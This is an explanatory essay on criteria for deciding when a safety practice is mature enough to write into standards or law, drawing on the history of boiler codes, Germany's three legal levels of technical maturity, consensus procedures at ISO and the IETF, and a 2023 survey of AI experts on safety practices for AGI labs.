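# Criteria for judging whether an engineering safety practice is mature enough to codify

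## What does it mean to codify a safety practice?

A safety practice is a repeatable way of designing, testing or running a technology so that it does less harm. Looking inside a steam boiler once a year is a safety practice, and so is crash-testing a car model before selling it. Most begin as the habit of a few engineers or a single firm, and some are later codified. To codify a practice is to write it into a formal standard, a code of practice or a legal rule that others should then follow.

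Somebody has to judge when a practice is ready to codify. If engineers are still changing it every few months, a rule will probably lock in the wrong version. If every competent firm has followed it for twenty years, the rule may be overdue, because the careless firms needed it. This judgement has become pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Policymakers in the United States and abroad are looking to standards to turn broad principles about AI into practice, according to *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote under a presidential order. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the useful experience comes from other fields.

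### Standards and the bodies that write them

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. In the wording that NIST quotes, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", with the aim of achieving the best possible order in a given context. A company's internal safety manual falls outside this definition because no recognised body has approved it. A code of practice recommends procedures for designing, making, installing, maintaining or using equipment, and it may or may not also be a formal standard.

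The definition does not require that the practice work. An older version in ISO (1976) was stricter, defining a standard as a document "based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The later wording, given in *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian national standards body (HZN), moves that phrase into a note on what standards "should" be based on. A committee can therefore satisfy the definition with a document whose technical basis is weak.

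Consensus requires neither unanimity nor proof. The *US/TAG Glossary* from WMIA, an American machinery trade association, describes it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. A committee can therefore reach consensus before it has any evidence.

Standards bodies develop formal standards. ISO and IEC work internationally, CEN-CENELEC works for Europe and DIN for Germany, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols. Their committees draw on industry, universities, governments and consumer groups. In the United States the private sector leads and the federal government is one participant among many; in many other countries the state directs more of the work. NIST describes a long process in either case. Research and pilot experiments come before anyone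 can usefully propose a standard. The committee then works towards consensus on a text. Afterwards, users often need further tools to apply it, such as reference implementations and procedures for checking conformity.

NIST reports that most standards bodies do not track the effect of a finished standard, and the figures they can collect, such as downloads and sales, are loose proxies at best. In 2026, NIST was still only outlining a possible way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals. A bad standard may therefore go unnoticed for a long time, which is one reason to examine a practice carefully before codifying it.

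### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Most standards are voluntary when published, but legislators and regulators can make them binding by referring to them in law. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00*, a state regulation, adopts by reference the 2019 rules for power boilers from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A boiler maker in that state must therefore follow rules that a private committee of engineers wrote. A law can also refer to a standard without fixing the edition, as a Massachusetts statute does when it mentions the "current" sections of the ASME code. This avoids tying the law to an edition that will become outdated, but it gives a private committee some control over future law. The same statute lets a manufacturer whose design the rules do not cover submit drawings to the state board for approval.

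European Union law takes a gentler approach, called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a "harmonised" standard to support a particular law. If a firm follows that standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A firm may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets those requirements. The standards are formally voluntary, but NIST cites a 2016 ruling in which the European Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law because they have legal effects. CEN-CENELEC has accepted a request to write such standards for the EU's AI Act.

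The remaining route is through lawsuits. In American negligence cases, judges often look to customs and standards to decide how much care the defendant owed. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI documents, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, already have potential legal weight for this reason. They add that custom does not settle the matter. In a 1932 case, a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Since the decision rested on cost, it is better evidence that following common practice is not a safe defence than that a court would enforce a voluntary standard. How much weight judges would give an AI framework remains open.

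### What a rule can fix

"Codifying a practice" can mean several rather different things, and they demand different amounts of knowledge.

The least demanding form of codification is terminology. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, defines AI concepts so that other documents can use the same terms. A test method goes further by specifying how to measure something, though it need not specify which result is good enough. ASME wrote a code for conducting boiler trials in 1884, decades before it wrote rules for building boilers.

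A process requirement prescribes the steps an organisation must take. For example, South Carolina's 2005 boiler law, which the National Board Bulletin's *South Carolina Boiler Safety Act* (2005) prints in full, requires a yearly inspection of power boilers, from the inside where possible. A performance requirement prescribes a measurable result and leaves the means open. It might require a boiler to hold a stated test pressure without leaking. A prescribed design also fixes the means, such as the material and thickness of the boiler's plates.

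NIST generally favours performance-based standards because they leave firms free to find better methods. But the quality of a performance requirement depends on how well performance can be measured. Where no accepted metric exists, NIST regards process-oriented frameworks as especially important. The record of AI standardisation is consistent with this. Of the 28 projects that the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published by June 2024, three focused on measurement, as did four of the 33 then in progress.

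Process requirements also have a weakness, because a firm can complete every step and still be unsafe. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole field "ready" or "unready", since its vocabulary may be ready to codify while its pass marks are far from ready. Legislators can choose the kind of rule that fits what is ready.

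### Codifying too late

Steam boilers in the United States are the classic case of a safety rule that came late. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880, the year the society was founded, and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. By 1890 the country had some 100,000 boilers in service, and a typical pressure rating had risen to 80 pounds per square inch, from 30 in 1850.

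Engineers knew how to build a sounder boiler. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a history of the American boiler inspectors' national board, a specialist inspection and insurance company was founded in Hartford in 1866, and the "Hartford Standards" for boilers date from 1888. A year later the manufacturers' own association adopted them as uniform specifications.

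On 20 March 1905 a reserve boiler dating from 1890 exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the National Board Bulletin, the chief engineer distrusted the boiler and used it reluctantly. It tore through the four-storey wooden building, the floors collapsed on one another, and broken gas lines fed the fire. Fifty-eight people died, two of them in the days that followed. The Bulletin reports 150 injured, and ASME reports 117. ASME's histories also date the explosion to 10 March, which seems to be a mistake. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published a month after the event in the Hartford insurer's journal, The Locomotive, gives 20 March, as does the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018).

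J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) records that Massachusetts passed its law on the operation and inspection of steam boilers in 1907. ASME's president, who headed a boiler company, proposed a national code in 1911. Invention & Technology notes that the chairman of the code committee had sat on the Massachusetts board. The committee also included professors, boiler makers, a steel producer and an insurance engineer.

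Some manufacturers objected to the proposed limits on pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. One Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of promoting state control of boiler design. ASME published the first edition of its boiler code, dated 1914, in 1915, in 114 small pages. The code grew partly out of one state's rules, and according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have since adopted parts of it by law.

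The national code came twenty-six years after the manufacturers' uniform specifications. It is hard to say how much of that delay was avoidable, because boilers were changing during those years and specifications that suited 1889 would have needed revision. A code for new boilers would not have removed the old one at Brockton either, although a duty to inspect boilers in use might have. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but it offers no figures and is not a neutral judge. The case does show that explosions were frequent, and that the trade had agreed on its own specifications, long before most of the country had a common rule.

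### Codifying too early

The opposite error is to codify a practice that is wrong or useless. NIST warned in 2024 that a standard written ahead of the underlying science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". A committee that must write a standard without sound research writes down the best guess of the day. Firms then spend money on complying, auditors learn to check for compliance, and a better method has to compete with one that already has official approval.

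NIST expects firms to mostly ignore a premature standard if it is voluntary, in which case the main loss is the committee's time. If they adopt it anyway, or a government requires it, the standard can impede innovation with little or no benefit. This is a general warning and not a case history like that of the boilers, so it cannot show how often the error happens. It suggests, however, that a mistake in a law does more harm than the same mistake in a guideline.

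Brown, Knee and Blind (2022) take a more favourable view of early standards in *The Role of Standardisation in Support of Emerging Technologies in the UK*, a study for the British government. They list the lock-in of old or inferior technology among the risks, but conclude from the literature that the benefits outweigh such risks, at least where the process is open and the standard contains no inaccessible intellectual property. However, they focus mainly on innovation, and a rule can benefit a market without making anyone safer. The stakeholders they consulted saw no single optimal time to standardise an emerging technology, because sectors differ and use standards for different purposes.

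Waiting for certainty also has risks. NIST observes that by the time a standard arrives, the technology may have changed, or established firms may have built their infrastructure around something else. In safety, people can also die during the delay. A good revision procedure reduces the harm from codifying too early or too late. The boiler code has had one for a century. Its 2001 edition ran to more than 16,000 pages, and supplementary "Code Cases" permit materials and methods that the main text does not yet cover.

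### Five tests of maturity

If no single moment is right for every technology, the decision to codify has to rest on the condition of the practice itself. Five tests are useful for judging that condition. They come from law (German law, for example, distinguishes three levels of technical maturity), the work of standards committees, and engineering. No standards body or legislature has adopted them as one official list. NIST, which applied its own readiness criteria to AI topics, acknowledged that the field still needs to work out how to evaluate readiness rigorously.

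- Practitioners should largely agree that the practice is sound, including those who had no part in inventing it.
- There should be a validated measure of its effect, meaning a measurement that gives repeatable results and tracks the safety property it claims to measure.
- The threat model, a stated account of what can cause harm, by what route and with what means, should be stable enough to outlast the writing of the rule.
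- The practice should have a track record, which is documented experience in real operation with the failures included.
- It should stand high on a readiness scale, such as the technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for successful operation.

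## How does German law grade technical maturity?

German statutes rarely describe a safe machine. They state a safety goal and then refer to one of three levels of technical knowledge. *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (Marburger, 1981) traces this branch of law to a Prussian cabinet order of 1 January 1831 on steam engines. By 1981 it covered pipelines, reactors and chemicals. The statutes had much the same structure throughout. They regulated permits and inspections, set broad goals, and left the technical details to open phrases such as *Stand der Technik*, the state of the art.

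The three levels rank how strict a firm's duty is, and stricter levels can require less mature practices. The lowest level requires only methods that the firm's trade has long since proven, while the highest may require a precaution that hardly anyone has used. By choosing a level, a legislator decides how mature a practice must be before firms have to follow it.

### The Kalkar case

The main authority on the levels is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a dispute about a nuclear reactor. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence to build or operate an installation that produces or splits nuclear fuel. The authority may grant one only if the applicant takes the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. On 18 December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction licence for the SNR-300 at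 Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor, which turns uranium into plutonium fuel while it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the licence revoked, and the local administrative court rejected his claim.

On 18 August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster held that section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed the licensing of fast breeders. An abstract of the decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, lists the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law as the principles at stake. The judges thought plutonium had such grave implications for public safety and civil rights that parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria. They referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

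On 8 August 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It agreed that parliament must make the crucial decisions itself where basic rights are at stake, and that whether to permit nuclear energy was such a decision. But it held that parliament had already made that decision by passing the Act, which also covered breeders. Kalkar was only a prototype, and nobody would decide on industrial use before the 1990s. If unforeseen developments later called the original policy into question, the constitution might require parliament to reconsider it.

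The remaining objection was that section 7 was too vague. The court replied that the precision a statute needs depends on its subject, and that knowledge about technical safety keeps changing. In its view, fixed requirements would have impeded both technical development and the protection of citizens, a "regression at the expense of safety". An open term obliges the licensing authority to keep adjusting its requirements, a task for which the court thought the executive better equipped than parliament. It described the open wording as a dynamic protection of fundamental rights. The court accepted some legal uncertainty where parliament would otherwise have to pass an impractical rule or none.

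The court also accepted that an authority may license a plant even though nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. But the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it must be.

The judges had left the future of breeder technology to the political branches, and political opposition kept the reactor from going into service. According to Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power and it never received an operating licence. The project ended in March 1991.

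### The three levels

Section 7 uses only the highest level. The Constitutional Court described the two lower levels to explain what the highest adds. DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association, credits the court's decision with combining three existing phrases into a single scheme.

| | Generally acknowledged rules of technology | State of the art | State of science and technology |
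|---|---|---|---|
| German term | *allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik* | *Stand der Technik* | *Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik* |
| Test | Practice has proven the method, and most practitioners accept it | The method is advanced, especially effective and workable | The latest scientific knowledge holds the precaution necessary |
| Needed proof | Experience in use and majority acceptance | Trials, or success with comparable methods in operation | Scientific findings that have survived testing |
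| Who decides | Authorities and courts, by finding the majority view | Authorities and courts, by assessing the technical facts | The licensing authority, by assessing the risk |
| What a court can check | Whether the majority does accept the method | The technical facts, usually with expert help | The authority's decision, without replacing its view of a scientific dispute |
| Example | The Criminal Code's offence of dangerous building | Section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act; the Hazardous Substances Ordinance | Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act |

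The lowest level comes from the building trade. The criminal code of 1871 punished builders who endangered others by breaking the generally acknowledged rules of building. In 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, held that a rule was generally acknowledged only if it was scientifically correct and the practitioners concerned knew it and regarded it as right. This is a sensible threshold for a crime, since a builder can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule that the trade doesn't know.

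The modern test has kept both parts. *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, cites a Federal Administrative Court decision of 30 September 1996. It describes the lowest level as covering principles and solutions that practitioners have tried and tested in the field and that most of them accept. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in Kalkar that a duty tied to majority opinion lags behind the technology.

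The middle level, the state of the art, no longer requires general acceptance. Marburger bases his definition on section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, which deals with pollution and other harmful effects of industrial plants. He defines the state of the art as safety solutions that draw on the newest findings and control a danger especially effectively. They need not have prevailed in practice, but trials must make their practical suitability appear assured. KAN quotes a similar definition from the Hazardous Substances Ordinance: the state of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods, with particular regard to comparable ones that have succeeded in the field. A few good installations can therefore be enough to raise the standard everyone must meet, and an industry cannot keep that standard low by declining to modernise.

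At the highest level, findings from sciences other than engineering also count, and in principle an outsider's opinion counts as much as the prevailing view. Marburger limits this to knowledge that researchers have tested by experiment and secured well enough against refutation. If every untested theory counted, the law would leave more room for error at its strictest level than at the two below, and might permit a higher risk. The highest level therefore does not depend on how many people use a precaution, but it still requires good evidence that the precaution is needed.

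Each higher level ties the duty more closely to current knowledge and is harder to apply. At the lowest level, a judge can ask experts what most of the trade does. At the middle level, majority practice no longer settles the case, and the Federal Constitutional Court conceded that authorities and courts have more trouble establishing and assessing the facts. Papier (1981) called the whole system of decision and review for large industrial projects substantially dysfunctional. Formal administrative procedures were followed by three tiers of courts, two of which examined the highly complex facts afresh.

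Courts later limited their own review of nuclear licences. The physicians' organisation IPPNW published a statement of claim about the Biblis nuclear plant that quotes a court letter of February 2008. According to the letter, the Federal Administrative Court held on 19 December 1985, in a case about the planned Wyhl plant, that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute, or of the resulting risk, with their own. As a result, judges examine the science least where the standard for operators is strictest, and people who live near a reactor depend heavily on the licensing authority's competence.

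### One relief valve, three duties

For example, a firm might want to run a steam boiler and need a device that releases steam before the pressure bursts the shell.

If the law refers to the generally acknowledged rules, a spring-loaded safety valve is enough. The firm has to show that it chose, set and tested the valve as most boiler engineers would. If someone disputes this, an expert can report what is usual in the trade.

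Suppose that a manufacturer has developed a monitor that detects a stuck valve and shuts off the burner. It has passed bench trials and run for two years at four plants, while everyone else still relies on the plain valve. Under the lowest level, the firm could ignore the monitor. Under the state of the art, it would probably have to fit one or something equally effective. The dispute would be over whether the bench trials reproduced the deposits that make valves stick, whether the four plants resemble this one, and whether the electronics can fail in a way that the old valve could not. Real boilers appear to fall under this middle level, since the Product Safety Act, according to KAN, required the state of the art for installations that need regular inspection.

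For the highest level, suppose the same device has to protect a nuclear plant. Researchers show by experiment that a certain fault would drive out a mixture of steam and boiling water, which a valve sized for steam alone could not release fast enough. Although no standard mentions the problem and few engineers have heard of it, the finding counts, and the operator must guard against the fault. What must the authority do if nobody can yet build any device that copes with the mixture?

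### Does feasibility limit the highest level?

Lawyers usually read the Kalkar decision to mean that the necessary precaution is not limited to what engineers can build today. If engineers cannot achieve it, the authority must refuse the licence. KAN cites the same decision but says the state of science and technology describes "what is technically feasible at the present time". Under that reading, the authority would demand the best valve available and then grant the licence.

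The abridged English translation of the decision has no passage on feasibility, but its reasoning fits the usual reading better. The Federal Constitutional Court tied the permissible probability of an accident to the gravity of the harm. If feasibility set the limit, a dangerous plant could be licensed simply because nobody knew how to make it safer, however grave the harm. The top level of the scheme would also add little, since the state of the art already covers advanced methods that have been shown to work.

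KAN's wording is probably a summarizing error, and an understandable one, because the court did speak of the "best possible" protection. The German engineers' association similarly places all three levels under safety-engineering feasibility in its memorandum on technical safety (VDI, 2007), although a section heading is weak evidence of a legal opinion. The difference matters to anyone who borrows the German scheme, because an immature remedy excuses the operator on KAN's account but stops the project on the usual reading.

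Whether cost limits the duty to take precautions is more open to dispute. The Constitutional Court held that precautions suffice when, by the state of science and technology, damage appears practically excluded, a test it called the standard of practical reason. Marburger observed that, read literally, the court's wording ignores cost, so only the limits of human knowledge end the duty. He thought this could not be right because engineers can improve almost any safety level if cost is no object. The duty would then have no practical end and would conflict with the constitutional principle of proportionality.

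Marburger proposed a different reading, in which cost is irrelevant where a danger is clear. But danger and acceptable risk differ only in degree, and no calculation can show whether danger begins at one accident per plant in 100,000 years or in ten million, so somebody has to make a value judgement. In the grey area between the two, he argued, the duty ends once the probability is sufficiently low and a further gain in safety would be out of proportion to the effort, with safety taking priority over economy in cases of doubt.

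This is an interpretation of the decision, and its author admits that the wording counts against it. It also does not resolve the feasibility question. An operator who declines to add a fourth backup valve because the third already makes failure very unlikely is in a different position from one who has no working valve.

### Why a DIN standard is only evidence

None of the three phrases specifies what an engineer should build. Marburger gives the example of a structural engineer checking whether a concrete ceiling will bear its load. Knowing that the ceiling must comply with the acknowledged rules is little help, because the engineer needs its thickness, the concrete mix, and the type and arrangement of the steel. Such details usually come from DIN and other private bodies, or from expert committees that the state sets up, rather than from statutes.

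Marburger reports that German statutes, unlike the Massachusetts boiler regulation, rarely adopted a particular edition of a standard by reference. More often, administrative regulations, which in principle bind only officials, linked the statute to the standard, or there was no formal link. The courts therefore had to decide what a DIN standard proves. KAN collects their answers, drawing on a 2016 expert report by Thomas Wilrich.

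The Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases, held on 1 March 1988 that DIN standards are particularly suitable for determining what safety requires because they reflect the rules that the circles concerned currently accept. In practice, a contractor who follows the current standard is presumed to have worked to the acknowledged rules, but an opponent can rebut this. The Federal Administrative Court gave the reason in its decision of 30 September 1996: a standard does not become an acknowledged rule merely by existing, and it is not necessarily the only one. On 14 May 1998 the Federal Court of Justice added that a DIN standard may reflect the acknowledged rules or lag behind them.

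A standard can also be too new. In a judgment of 10 March 1987, the Federal Court of Justice stressed that standards are not legislation and that one may critically examine whether they should apply. According to KAN, this holds especially for a recent standard that has yet to prove itself in practice.

The two kinds of mismatch call for different remedies. Suppose an old standard requires operators to test a relief valve every two years, but after several failures most of them have begun to test it yearly. A firm that follows the standard now falls short of even the lowest legal level, so the committee should revise its text. Now suppose a new standard requires the electronic monitor, which few plants have tried. The committee has agreed on the monitor but the trade has not, so publication alone does not make it an acknowledged rule. It may well be the state of the art, but the trade needs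 time and experience with it.

This puts standards committees in an awkward position. The rules of ISO, CEN-CENELEC and DIN require them to take account of the state of the art, but a court will treat the finished text mainly as evidence of the lower level. KAN attributes the gap to time, since the text is fixed at publication while the technology keeps developing. It concludes that a standard must match the state of the art at least on the day it is published, and that committee members may not settle for the lowest common denominator when they disagree. That is a reasonable demand from a body that speaks for workplace safety, but the case law does not guarantee that committees meet it.

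Who writes the text also matters. The state's expert committees bring together officials, accident insurers, inspection bodies, standards organisations, scientists and industry. They have to aim for a high level of safety and treat economic conditions as secondary. DVGW reports the criticism that these committees work less openly than private standards bodies. In particular, they lack a procedure for public objections, which DVGW regards as a core element of generally acknowledged rules. DVGW has an interest in the comparison because it writes technical rules itself. The criticism is still persuasive, because if a rule's authority rests on practitioners' acceptance, outsiders need some way to object before it takes effect.

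### The same words with other meanings

Readers who know the international terms can easily misunderstand the German ones. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the international standards vocabulary, defines the state of the art as the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. It defines an acknowledged rule of technology as a technical provision that a majority of representative experts acknowledge as reflecting the state of the art.

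Guide 2 defines the state of the art as a condition of technology, and an acknowledged rule as a text that most experts accept as recording it. German law instead ranks the two as different levels, so a method can be state of the art rather than an acknowledged rule because most practitioners have not caught up with it. Because Guide 2 refers to "consolidated" findings, its state of the art is also closer to the lowest German level than to the middle one. The electronic monitor, with its four plants and two years of use, would be a doubtful case of the state of the art under Guide 2 but a strong one under the German definition.

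Under Guide 2, a standard that the interested parties prepared through consultation and consensus is also presumed to be an acknowledged rule at the time of its approval. The German courts start from a similar presumption but look more closely at what has happened since approval and at whether a new text has yet proven itself in use.

In European product law, the official guide to the Machinery Directive, as KAN summarises it, calls for the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost. Whether a cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that category of machine and the severity of the harm. Manufacturers need not adopt solutions still under development. This standard is clearer about cost than the German definitions and more lenient about new technology, since a method that works at a few plants may not be on general sale. The European Commission's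 guide to product rules also uses the phrase "generally acknowledgeable state of the art", and the EU's AI Act has nearly the same wording. To a German lawyer, the phrase seems to combine two separate levels.

### The complaint about vagueness

Critics have objected to all three phrases since before Kalkar, but the objection is most serious for the middle one, the state of the art. At the lowest level there is a majority practice to find, and at the highest the courts now defer to the authority, but neither is true of the middle level. In Marburger's account, critics argue that open terms have so little content that authorities and courts end up deciding how much risk the public must bear, which they are not equipped to do. The critics also say that a company about to invest in a large plant cannot tell in advance what the law will demand, and that technical standards do not solve the problem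 because they are not binding.

The variety of phrases makes the problem worse. DVGW notes that legal writers have counted about forty such clauses in German legislation, including separate ones for building, for safety technology and for "new, secured scientific findings". Marburger, who took the objections seriously, cited the Chemicals Act of 1980 as an example to avoid because it introduced yet another phrase, the "state of scientific knowledge". He recalled that the jurist Justus Wilhelm Hedemann had warned almost fifty years earlier against a flight into general clauses, and added that this can look like avoiding political responsibility.

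Some critics wanted ministries to write the technical details into binding ordinances. Another jurist, Lukes, proposed expert bodies whose decisions would have the force of law. These could sit within a ministry or, if the constitution were changed, serve as specialised parliaments under the legislature. Both proposals would give investors more certainty, but they would also bring back the problem that led the Constitutional Court to accept open terms, because a binding figure stays in force until somebody amends it, even if engineers have since learned better.

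The Federal Constitutional Court's answer in Kalkar is a good defence of open terms in general, but it gives little help to a firm choosing a valve. Later definitions help somewhat more. The Hazardous Substances Ordinance starts from comparable methods that have already succeeded in operation, so a firm can look for actual plants instead of speculating about what is advanced. TRGS 460, a technical rule under the same ordinance, sets out a procedure for determining the state of the art. The firm must still judge whether another plant is comparable and how much better a new method must be. Buying to the current DIN standard does not settle the matter either, because the standard is evidence of what the trade accepts, and the trade's acceptance is not the test for the state of the art, the middle level.

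## When do practitioners agree enough?

Agreement among practitioners, one of the five tests, is hard to judge because one must decide whom to ask and what to conclude from their answers. A committee may agree on a standard that the wider trade has never tried, which is why German courts do not treat every new DIN standard as an acknowledged rule.

### Consensus in a committee

Guide 2 defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. The details are in the joint procedural directives of ISO/IEC (2026), which ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on 5 October 2026.

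Under these directives, opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of an affected interest maintains it in minuted meetings and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are affected. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but need not succeed. Opponents can appeal, but they have no veto.

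Suppose a committee is drafting a standard for the electronic monitor that detects a stuck boiler valve, and an insurer objects that the monitor fails in damp boiler rooms. The committee's leaders have to work on the problem if other insurers agree and persist, but they can record the objection and move on if they conclude that only one firm is worried. The outcome depends partly on who objects, even though that doesn't change how damp affects the monitor.

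The draft then goes to the national standards bodies, which have one vote each. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 24 participating members vote and nobody else does, a result of 16 to 8 meets the first condition but not the second, so the draft needs at least 18 votes in favour. Abstentions are not counted, so if 15 of the 24 abstain, seven votes to two are enough.

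A country's vote against a draft counts only if it gives technical reasons, while a vote in favour needs none. The result can therefore show that few countries had a technical objection, but it is not evidence that the practice works.

Committees also work to a deadline, because ISO cancels any project not approved within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year for an international standard. If technical issues remain open, the committee can publish a Technical Specification, an intermediate document. This option is sensible because committees facing a deadline may otherwise be tempted to settle a question before anyone has the evidence to answer it.

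### Rough consensus

The IETF, which writes internet protocols, has no formal members, so it cannot decide by counting votes. It relies instead on "rough consensus", which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains as a way of dealing with objections. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with a proposal will always hear complaints, since every engineering choice has drawbacks. A more useful question is whether anyone cannot live with the proposal, and why.

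The group then has to answer the objection, but it does not have to change its decision. In Resnick's example, an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y is more elegant. The others agree, but they already have a lot of code similar to X and think an untested protocol would be too risky. If the chair judges that the group has really considered the objection, there is rough consensus for X even if the engineer remains unhappy.

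Resnick argues that rough consensus depends more on whether a group has answered the objections than on how many people raise them. A hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the five may have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. A group might also have rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred are repeating a complaint that it has already answered.

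Resnick also describes two kinds of false agreement that a chair who looks only for agreement would mistake for the real kind. In the first, a minority still believes that a proposal is deeply flawed but is too tired to keep arguing. In the second, two camps each drop their objection to the other's proposal, and the finished document contains the flaws of both proposals.

For safety questions, rough consensus is a better model than a voting threshold, because an objection stays on the agenda until somebody deals with it. However, it depends heavily on the chair's technical judgement, and Resnick concedes that IETF groups often let the majority win without considering minority concerns. A group also cannot answer an objection that nobody has thought of. The IETF's motto pairs rough consensus with "running code", meaning that practical experience should count for more than a theoretical design.

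### Measuring agreement in the field

Most practitioners never sit on a committee, so somebody has to study them directly to learn whether they accept a practice.

The Delphi method surveys a panel of experts in rounds. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, and the organisers send back a summary of the answers with the reasons given. The experts may then revise their answers, and the process repeats. Anonymity keeps senior or talkative people from dominating, and any disagreement that survives several rounds is probably real. Convergence is harder to interpret, since some experts may move towards the middle because they are persuaded and others because they want to finish. The organisers should also decide beforehand what share of the panel counts as agreement, so that they can't choose a figure to fit the result.

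Comparing written procedures shows what firms have committed to do, while a survey collects opinions. A researcher might collect the manuals of ten boiler operators and note how often each requires a valve test, at what pressure, and which result requires shutting the boiler down. All ten manuals may have a chapter on valve testing and still differ on every figure in it. The frontier safety frameworks that AI developers publish can be compared in the same way.

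Manuals can describe procedures that nobody follows, so the remaining step is an audit, in which an outsider checks records, questions staff and watches the test. Audits show actual practice most accurately, but they are expensive and need the firm's cooperation. If they are voluntary, careless firms may decline, which would make agreement look wider than it is.

### The 2023 survey of AI experts

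*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on which safety practices for advanced AI already had broad support. The researchers invited 92 experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 responded. About half worked at "AGI labs", the paper's term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most of the other respondents came from universities, think tanks and nonprofit organisations.

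The experts rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with all but one of the 50 statements. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something dangerous), third-party audits and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. The statement that labs should notify one another before releasing a powerful model had the lowest mean rating, 0.4.

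These figures are high for a young field, but the statements were deliberately abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised agreement. They consider the abstraction an advantage because others can work out the details of ideas that already have support. The median respondent gave about 45 ratings in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds each, which is enough time to approve of an idea but hardly enough to assess a procedure.

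The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew, and recommend that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also drew some of the statements from what the labs were already doing or planning. Both reviewers in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* rated the paper highly, but one objected that the labs were partly agreeing with their own practices. Respondents from labs had the highest average agreement, at 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

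The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the respondents were thinking of the models and companies of early 2023. Its question also differed from the one a standards body faces, because an expert can believe that labs should audit their models without believing that anyone knows how to do it well. The field could regularly survey experts on how mature each candidate practice is and which ones standards bodies should take up first. These surveys would be more useful if they described a specific version of each practice, because repeated answers could then show whether experts were coming to agree on a method or only on its name.

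### How agreement can mislead

The survey shows that people can agree on a practice without agreeing on what it involves. Respondents strongly supported the statement that outside scrutiny should increase with a model's capabilities, but Schuett and colleagues say it is unclear whether this means larger red teams, a combination of methods or more time. They also held a workshop for the people they had invited to the survey, and 21 attended. When asked what stood in the way of best practices, participants mentioned the lack of criteria for judging audits and capability evaluations, two of the practices with 98% support. If a law only required companies to "conduct an audit", each company would have to decide what counts as one.

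Experts may also share a blind spot. If twenty engineers trust a valve because they have all read the same test report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report. An industry can also have reasons not to look for problems. The research on Fukushima that Kierans and colleagues cite also describes a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An outsider with no stake in the answer might have helped there, where more signatures from inside the industry would not. This is a good reason to ask whether people who had no part in inventing a practice also accept it.

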